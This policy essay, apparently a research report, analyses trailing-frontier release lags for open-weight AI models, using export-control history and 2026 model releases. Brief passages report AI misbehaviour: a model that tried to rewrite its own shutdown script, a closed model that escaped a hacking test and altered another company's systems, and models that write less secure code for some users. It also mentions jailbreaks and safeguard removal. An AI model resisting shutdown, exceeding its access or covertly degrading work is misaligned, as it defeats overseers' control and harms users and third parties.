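Landolt and colleagues model a developer who can give a new AI model to defenders first, release it to everyone at once, or withhold it from everyone. Defenders take longer than attackers because they have to find a flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. They estimate that, for a single flaw, an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average and a defender about 10, so the attacker finishes first if both have it. An attacker who has only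 the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so giving Mythos Preview to defenders alone lets them finish first, although users then take about another nine weeks to install the patch.

Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best window for Mythos Preview was about 168 days. That is close to the recent lag in hacking, but the agreement means little because their success rates for each step came from five expert personas played by GPT-5.1, and they chose a value for what delay costs a developer without any data. The best window also fell from 24 weeks with two flaws to fix to 12 with one. Attackers in their model cannot get a substitute until the window ends, which makes waiting look safer than it does in Commey's model. Their more reliable finding is that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and gain little when both models improve equally.

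Project Glasswing gave defenders a period of early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in the project with technology firms in China and Russia that had no access. Relative to those firms, the American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

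The number of exploited flaws did not change, so Mosk's results show that the extra disclosures led to neither more attacks nor fewer. Mosk could not tell whether users installed the patches. Firms outside the project may have benefited a little indirectly, because independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, moved much of their work from the partners' software to other companies' products.

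### Whether a delay makes companies finish too early

A mandatory delay could also change what developers do before it starts. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) argues that such delays lead companies to announce their models too early. In Qi's model, two companies improve their products until release, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Each is tempted to release just before the other, so both release sooner than would be best for society.

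A regulator then makes each company wait a period Δ between announcing a model and releasing it, and forbids any improvement during the wait. Qi concludes that companies that would have released at time t* will announce at t* − Δ instead. They would still release at t*, but with a worse model.

Qi's algebra does not support this conclusion. The delay multiplies the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate. Qi finds the announcement date by setting the two payoffs equal, so the factor cancels and the solution is still t*. The companies would therefore still announce at t*, and they would release the same model, no worse than before, at t* + Δ.

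Even a repaired proof would apply poorly to a delay on weights. Qi says that delays backfire only if development stops during the wait, competition is intense, and companies get the benefit of being first when they announce rather than when they release. Competition is intense, as OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks in November 2025. But a delay that applies only to weights does not stop development, because the developer can sell access to the closed model and keep improving it. The developer also gets the commercial benefit of being first as soon as customers can use the closed model, so a later date for the weights gives it little reason to rush.

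Companies that compete mainly by publishing weights, such as Z.ai, have more to gain from an early place in the queue, so it matters more to them what starts the waiting period. If every developer had to wait a set time after registering its own model, a company could register an unfinished one to start the wait sooner. Registering early achieves nothing if the lag runs from the date when another company's closed model first reached the same capability. A company whose own closed model set the frontier could still start the lag sooner by releasing that model before it was ready.

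Qi also assumes that better models do less harm and that a perfect one does none. This makes sense for accidents, since a more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, but a better model is usually more helpful to a criminal. If a delay did lead companies to publish weaker weights, misuse would probably fall.

In an extension of the model, Qi argues that open weights speed up the race. A company that is behind may publish its weights to reduce the leader's advantage, as Qi thinks Meta did with Llama. A leader that expects this will release sooner to earn money before that happens. If that is right, making companies wait before they publish weights would give the leader less reason to hurry.

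## Export and licensing limits tied to what others already sell

Commey's model depends on who can get a substitute, a question governments have faced before. In the 1990s, the US government set a performance limit on computer exports and raised it as similar machines became easier to buy. It later took a similar approach to satellite images. Both rules tied what a company could sell to a moving frontier, as a trailing-frontier policy would.

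### The limit on computers

During the Cold War, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Officials worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Small computers became impossible to control once factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first personal computers. Supercomputers still came from only a few firms, mostly American and Japanese. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control them jointly, at first by listing the ten or so fastest models and from 1991 by setting a performance limit.

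The unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A manufacturer calculated it from the hardware design, mainly from how fast each processor carried out instructions and the length of the numbers it handled. Nobody had to run a program, so an official could check the figure against a specification sheet. But MTOPS left out memory and largely ignored the speed of the connections between processors, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently.

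From January 1996, the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Its closest allies could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost no powerful ones. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table gives the general limit for the first two dates and the third-tier limit after that.

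| Date set | Level above which exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

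The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the eight years to January 2002, doubling about every ten months on average. But the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). If the 1996 limit had stayed in place, companies would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary office computers to China.

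### A lower and an upper bound

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) reasoned that export controls on computers rest on three premises: some important military uses need a powerful computer, hostile countries are able to pursue those uses, and governments are able to control the computers. Controls have no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and they do not work if the third is false.

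They derived two bounds on a sensible limit from these premises. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that governments can no longer control, or of the best one that hostile countries already have, whichever is higher. Governments can keep track of a $10 million machine that the manufacturer installs at a few dozen sites, but not of a workstation that resellers sell by the thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular design became uncontrollable about two years after its launch.

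The upper bound comes from the military uses. The researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer that would do each job. If C(t) is the lower bound at date t and R is the performance that a particular use requires, a limit T can block that use only if

C(t) < T < R

If T is below C(t), exporters have to apply for licences to sell machines that buyers can easily get anyway. If T is above R, a hostile buyer can get a good enough computer without a licence. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including the design of sonar sensors and the processing of radar images. Another group, which included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear explosions, needed 10,000 to 15,000. They expected the lower bound to rise quickly:

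| Year | Lower bound, in MTOPS | Uses that a limit could still block |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Both groups |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Both groups |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Mainly the group from 10,000 up |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Only uses that need more than this |

A government still has to choose a limit between the bounds. It can set T just above C(t) to control everything it can, or just below the next group of dangerous uses. In 1995, very few military uses fell between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would have allowed some more trade with little harm to security.

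When C(t) rises past R for a use, the bounds have crossed and a limit can no longer block that use. By 1995 this had happened to basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, although officials still cited both as the main reasons for the controls. Goodman and colleagues wanted governments to list the uses they were trying to block and remove each one once a buyer could do it just as cheaply on uncontrollable machines. If the list became empty, there would be no reason to keep the controls. The policy would also fail if manufacturers began building the best computers from parts so common that the best uncontrollable computers were almost as fast.

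The gap between the bounds can narrow from both sides, because programmers find ways to do the same job with fewer calculations, which lowers R. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted a review at least once a year. They observed that the government tended to delay reviews until industry had complained long enough. They forecast that the lower bound would pass the civilian limit of 7,000 in 1997, and the government did not raise that limit until 1999.

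A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that an enforceable limit on computing would seriously hold back.

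### What government auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the reasoning behind the limits in four reports between 1998 and 2006. The first, *Export Controls* (1998), found no data to support the Stanford study's claim that computers up to a certain level were uncontrollable. The study had suggested, for example, that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO also found that the government had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the level the study called uncontrollable, and that officials could not explain why.

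GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what it means for a product to be available. Under the Export Administration Act, a product has foreign availability if controlled countries can get it without restriction from outside the United States, it is similar in quality to the American one, and there is enough of it to make the American controls ineffective. GAO applied this test and found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to countries such as China and Russia. The few Japanese and European suppliers faced export controls of their own, and the computers that China, India and Russia built were well behind.

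Commerce called foreign availability an outdated "Cold War concept". It looked instead at worldwide availability, which included American computers already sold too widely to track. This standard better describes what a determined buyer can get, but it lets a country's own sales justify further sales. If American companies sell enough 5,000-MTOPS machines in Europe, those machines become uncontrollable and the limit goes up. A release rule for AI would have the same problem if it let developers count their own earlier models as substitutes.

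By 2000, researchers could also avoid the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, against a limit of 28,000 for a single machine, and called the controls ineffective. But officials at Los Alamos said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer.

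The government next raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies that would build these machines, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for a higher limit, and Commerce had done no formal study to check it. A regulator could make the same mistake if it relaxed a rule on AI weights because it expected a rival to publish a similar model soon.

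A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit to Congress with a report on foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. The reports covered availability far more fully than the other two. The president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although the 1998 study had identified 172 that ran on computers at or below the new limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found a similar omission. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and the 2006 change would have let companies export all but one of them to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly for anyone to analyse them all.

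The limit therefore depended much more on which computers were already on the market than on the danger they posed. Officials could estimate the lower bound from sales figures and product announcements, but to estimate the upper bound they needed to know what foreign weapons programmes could do with a given computer, and nobody had collected that information systematically.

MTOPS also became outdated. In December 1997, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that a delivered computer's performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Replacing MTOPS took another eight years, because the countries that coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement had to agree on a new formula. They agreed on one in December 2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

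### Satellite images

An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate a satellite that takes pictures of the Earth. Until 2014, these licences barred companies from selling ordinary customers images that showed details smaller than half a metre.

In 2000 NOAA also used a delay, allowing Space Imaging to collect half-metre images but making it wait 24 hours before releasing the sharpest ones. The delay could protect ships or soldiers, who would probably have moved by then, but it did nothing to hide a missile silo. Dangerous AI capabilities are more like the silo, since a method of attack does not stop working simply because time passes.

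A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those already available commercially. In practice the limit was two metres until 2020, when NOAA changed it to 0.4 metres because foreign companies were already selling images that sharp.

In May 2020, NOAA applied a similar idea to all private imaging satellites. An earlier draft had sorted satellites into low and high risk. It would also have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres and banned companies from sending radar data abroad, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020). The final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sorts satellites by who else offers comparable data:

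- Tier 1 covers data that are "substantially the same" as those from sources NOAA does not license, which means foreign ones. As The Space Review explains, these satellites face few rules because restricting them would achieve little.
- Tier 2 covers data that customers can get only from other American licensees.
- Tier 3 covers data that nobody else offers. NOAA can impose extra conditions on these satellites, but only temporarily, generally for no more than three years.

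Tier 1 resembles a test of marginal uplift, because it depends on what a new satellite adds to what customers can already buy. Tier 3 is closer to Ngo's fixed disclosure period. It restricts a new capability for a set time while the government looks for ways to adapt, and the restrictions then end whether or not the government has found any.

Two features of the rule would be risky for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership in Commercial Satellite* says that officials must consider planned data as well as data already on the market, so they could repeat the Itanium mistake. It also says that the government may not add conditions after issuing a licence. That gives satellite investors certainty, but users often discover new abilities in an AI model after its release, and a developer that has only a closed version could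 still respond to new conditions.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's government has required chipmakers, chiefly TSMC, to keep their factories abroad at least one generation of technology behind those at home, a rule known as N−1. The rule is mainly meant to preserve Taiwan's industrial lead, so it provides no evidence about whether a lag reduces misuse.

Taiwan's N−1 rule shows how unstable and ambiguous such a limit can be. In early 2025, the economics minister dropped the restriction, saying "times have changed", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions as TSMC begins production*. Within months, parliament passed a law that the premier said would bring N−1 back, according to heise online's *Now official*. By December, officials were considering a lag of two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban that would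 prevent manufacturing its newest chip* estimated that this could mean two years or four, depending on how generations are counted. TSMC also expected to have two flagship processes from late 2026, and it was unclear which one the government would count from.

### What applies to model weights

The two bounds apply well to AI. The lower bound is the best substitute that misusers already have. The upper bound is the least capable model that would make a particular harm feasible. Suppose the closed frontier scores 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, the best open model scores 80, and serious harm requires 90. A sensible limit is then between 80 and 90. A fixed lag might set the limit at 70, which would block models that give misusers nothing new, or at 95, which would allow a dangerous one. It isn't possible to tell which from the lag alone.

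Regulators would have to update an AI limit more often than the US government updated its computer limits. Even at about 1.3 points a month, the slower pace estimated from Epoch AI's figures, the frontier would gain about 16 points between annual reviews. That is twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) suggested indexing the computer limit to technical progress instead of fixing it. Indexing would keep an AI limit above the lower bound without waiting for a review, but it would also raise it past the upper bound unless regulators capped it.

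AI has no unit as convenient as MTOPS. Manufacturers could calculate a computer's rating before selling it, but an AI model's score depends partly on who tests it and how. People can also run a cheap model many times or combine several models, much as they can cluster computers, so a limit based on a single attempt by a single model could understate what people can do with it.

The biggest difference between computers and open weights is that governments can count and license hardware. The United States could set one limit for France and another for China, and approve a sale to a weather service while refusing one to a weapons laboratory. When a developer publishes weights, everyone gets them at once, so the limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous user. The US government nearly always refused to license computer sales to that kind of buyer.

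Governments could also sometimes undo a bad sale. In 1997, American officials discovered that a Chinese military research institute had obtained a computer made by Sun Microsystems, and it went back to the United States that November. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained more than a dozen American computers, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was, but not what it was calculating. They could not even locate all the copies of a model's weights, because nobody has a list of them.

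Computers became uncontrollable gradually, as manufacturers sold thousands of them over about two years, so officials had some time to notice a mistake and tighten the rules. A published model becomes uncontrollable after the first few downloads and raises the lower bound immediately. This kind of licensing can therefore work only before publication, while the developer still chooses who may use the closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

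## Holding back when other developers release, and what it costs

Licensing a model before publication limits misuse only if nobody else publishes a similar one. At the pace of 2026, a rival would usually publish one within three to seven months, so a developer who promised to wait a year would, for much of that year, be withholding a model when people could already download a similar one.

### What one developer's wait achieves

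Suppose a capability first appears in a closed model in January. A developer that has promised a one-year lag could publish an equivalent open-weight model in April, and a rival publishes one in May. The promise keeps the capability from the public for one month. For the other eight months, the developer holds back only its own version. If the developer is ready after r months, the first rival publishes after R months and the required lag is L months, the wait delays public availability by

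min(L, R) − r

months, or not at all if the result is negative.

The effect also depends on how many developers wait. The table shows what happens if the same five developers, who each need between 6 and 18 months to match a new closed model, adopt a two-year lag one at a time.

| Developers observing the lag | Average time to first open release | Added by the latest to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | – |
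| 1 | 8.4 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 9 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 12 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 12 months |

If one developer doesn't take part, the lag adds only a quarter of the delay it would add if all of them did. The example assumes that the developers are equally fast and work independently. If one is clearly ahead, its promise to hold back adds much more than 12 days of delay.

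Skilled attackers can download a rival developer's model the day it comes out. Casual attackers may need a little longer, because the best models require expensive hardware and somebody has to remove the refusals first. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past its safeguards, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

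If every developer observed a lag, casual attackers would have to wait for most or all of it, but skilled ones could still steal weights, trick a closed model or train their own model. If those routes took two years on average, 39 per cent of skilled attackers would have the capability after one year. The lag would therefore mainly delay casual attackers. In Commey's model, the number of casual attackers mattered more than how fast skilled attackers found substitutes.

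### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said in its launch post, quoted by SemiAnalysis, that the weights would follow "soon in two weeks". It published them on 28 August. The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Those abilities partly surprised Z.ai, which writes on GLM-5.3's download page that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not aimed for so large a gain in exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During the two weeks, customers could use the model through Z.ai's services, while selected security partners worked with it in controlled environments.

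One developer's restraint could have made a difference here, because no other open-weight model was close to GLM-5.3 at building attacks. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 with a six-hour limit per task, compared with 70 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 39 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was still the open model that Barry used to measure the hacking lag in October. If Z.ai had waited until then to release it, an open model this good at building attacks would probably have become available about two months later than it did.

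Two weeks was enough time for testing but left little for defence. Even with the fastest deployment in Commey's main range, defenders would finish within two weeks only about 14 per cent of the time. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reported. The company presented the release as a benefit to defenders, saying its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

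### What the American review covers

By August 2026 the US government was running a voluntary safety review of new frontier models but had disclosed very little about it. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models. MacCarthy attributed this partly to a campaign against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, led by Nvidia and a new lobby group for smaller technology companies. MacCarthy thought the campaign went too far by also winning an exemption from safety review.

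Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, reached the internet during a hacking test because an outside tester had set up the test incorrectly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review excludes open weights, 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can switch off 1.1 but cannot recall 1.2 once its weights are published.

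Some people defend the exclusion by arguing that users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replied that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. A better reply is that a review can test a model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

Over the summer, US officials discussed banning Chinese open models. But as of mid-October, the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhou described a narrower approach that combined technical defences against distillation, limits on what government agencies may buy, and support for American open models.

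### What export controls can still reach

Export controls can cut off access to a closed model almost immediately. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

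No government could do this to GLM-5.3. Its Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in one month, and other users have published 37 compressed versions. Khawam concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Hosting is one such chokepoint, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and most people have to rent the hardware to run it. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users. That would hinder casual attackers much more than a criminal group that can buy its own machines or rent them abroad. Z.ai makes limited use of this chokepoint. Its licence requires a security review from any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to sell access to GLM-5.3. But smaller hosts are exempt,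 and Ament and colleagues found that no host blocked their attacks on Firefox.

Governments can also act before a model exists. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation brings Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If Amodei is right, tighter limits on chips and large-scale distillation would lengthen the lag for every Chinese developer without a rule on releasing weights. They would also slow the development of harmless Chinese models, and nobody has measured how many months either limit would add to the lag.

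### China's two aims

The larger changes since August have come from China, whose companies publish most of the best open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that President Xi Jinping's July speech called both for encouraging open source and openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them, though many observers took Xi's call for openness as full support for open weights.

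The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that it did not consider their risks unacceptable. Open releases have brought China prestige and foreign users, and have put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

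In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or interface. An account affiliated with state television then announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration would give the government a checkpoint just before publication, when any lag has to be imposed. The proposal as reported sets no waiting period, but China could add one without creating a new system.

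DeepSeek published its own rules on 3 December. It will compare each new model with the best open-weight model and with leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
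| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek will test, without the filters that protect its own website, every model it plans to publish. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without these filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

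DeepSeek's rules require the most scrutiny for models with no open substitute, where a single developer's restraint achieves the most. But they set no minimum wait, and every L2 release raises the level that counts as L1 for the next model. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, product, safety and other teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

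MiniMax has tried holding back abilities instead of a whole model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company restricted some of its new M4 model's abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly reported breaks. The arrangement gives some defenders a head start, but not the foreign companies and volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

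### The dispute over open weights

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They accept that published weights carry distinct risks and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they oppose banning open weights. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix flaws. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

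The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits products that a company can withdraw, but with open weights, the first demonstrated harm may come from a model that nobody can recall. A lag is meant to prevent this. The signatories also don't promise in the letter to publish their own best models, and Google and OpenAI keep theirs closed.

Amodei replied within days, denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks.

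Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show whether a model builds working attacks, but not how long hospitals will take to install the patches, so they can settle only part of the dispute. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include China, so his proposal needs much the same cooperation as a general lag.

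Critics suspect the closed developers' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others say scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI has taken both sides to some extent. Three weeks after the letter's date, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills like those of GLM-5.3 would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A commercial motive is a reason to check these warnings, and independent tests by CAISI and Epoch AI support the warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

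Two weeks before the letter, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had raised a more practical objection. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted that within six months Washington would ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2. He argued that if China allowed the same models, criminals could easily download them, and the ban would mainly hinder law-abiding Americans. He added that closed models leak too, since a group on the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its most restricted trial. He concluded that only a global agreement could cap the capabilities of open models, and that the world was not close to one.

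The table of five developers supports Lambert's view of national rules, because partial participation achieves so little. But a wider agreement may be more likely than it seemed in July. Few companies publish weights near the frontier, and most of them answer to a single government, which now wants them to register before publishing. An agreement between China and the United States would cover nearly all of them. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on safety reviews, which would give the United States something to bargain with.

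Ben Brooks had objected to the lag itself a year earlier, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He noticed that OpenAI and Meta were both moving towards releasing open models behind the frontier while keeping their frontier models closed, and citing uncertain risks as the reason. Brooks thought governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce through less burdensome measures, such as fixing software or controlling the ingredients of weapons. On this view, confidence in a risk estimate matters as well as the size of the risk, so a speculative catastrophe does not justify a definite loss of access.

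Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer true of hacking. Brooks's demand for evidence has held up better. It counts against a uniform lag for all models, but not against delaying a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests. Brooks would also accept mandatory outside evaluation before release and a documented decision to publish, which is close to what Amodei proposed.

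### What a lag costs

If only one developer waits, people can use a rival's comparable open model instead, so the delay loses most of its safety benefit but also does users little harm. Someone who could not download GLM-5.3 in August could download Kimi K3, which had the same overall score. The developer that waits loses the most, because users and attention go to its rivals. If every developer waits, the delay protects people for longer, but users have no equally good open model to turn to.

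Higher prices are the easiest of these drawbacks to see. On Artificial Analysis' general index in August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 and cost $0.68 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34, more than three times as much. But the closed model Grok 4.6 scored 61 and cost $0.84, so customers who only wanted a cheap, capable model would not have had to pay much more without GLM-5.3.

During a lag, the developer could still sell access to its model, but other companies could not host it. When the weights are public, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts can all offer the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Publication also helps developers that are short of chips, because outside hosts can serve some of their users. Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users while training new models.

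A lag would leave researchers without recent models whose inner workings they can study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A lag would be less harmful because older models would remain available, but researchers would discover some problems only after closed versions had been in use for months. Businesses would also have to wait to adapt new models. Brooks counted about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama that developers had shared by August 2025.

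Some defenders need weights that they control, as Hugging Face did in July when closed models refused to help. It used GLM-5.2 instead, which the software company Graphistry has called the first open model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Customers can also lose access to closed models through no fault of their own, as those who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 did overnight after the June export order. A developer could reduce the harm to defenders during a lag by giving vetted ones a version that does not refuse security work, but a government order could still cut off their access.

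A lag that applied only to American companies would also increase dependence on Chinese models. A one-year rule would have put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, more than twice as far behind the closed frontier as it was in early December, while Moonshot could keep publishing models about two months behind. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. It adds that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others.

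Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, expects an American withdrawal from open-weight releases to make the safety problem worse. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, which could help its researchers develop safeguards that are hard for users to remove and share those safeguards with China. Hedlin also thinks the two countries could agree on limits more easily if both had frontier open models, because each would be giving up something similar. Otherwise, China could dismiss an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. To support American frontier open models, Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

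### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

Writing for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a different bargain in October 2026. The leading American laboratories had asked Congress for legal protection from antitrust law (a "safe harbour") so that they could cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

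Gupta and colleagues think developers choose Chinese models partly because American labs release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so developers can't plan around the releases. American labs rarely release even their old models openly, partly because they fear distillation. Protecting labs that cooperate against distillation would make it less risky for them to release models, and regular releases would give American companies an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek.

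The schedule would limit how long a laboratory could keep a safe model closed, whereas a trailing-frontier policy sets the shortest time a developer must wait. This would also address the fear that a temporary delay will become permanent. The evaluation has to come first, so a dangerous model would stay closed even when its release date arrived. The result would depend heavily on whether the evaluators compared the model with existing open models or with a fixed limit on risk.

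The safe harbour might also make it easier for developers to arrange a general lag. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and protection for cooperation on safety could allow American laboratories to adopt a common waiting period. But the period would not bind Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, and if any of them released a model with the same capability after a few months, a longer American wait would do little to keep that capability from attackers.

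## Six release rules applied to one dangerous capability

Laboratories or governments could adopt a uniform waiting period, or they could tie release to the size of the capability gap, what people can already download, a fixed level of danger, or the state of society's defences. These rules can give release dates years apart for the same model.

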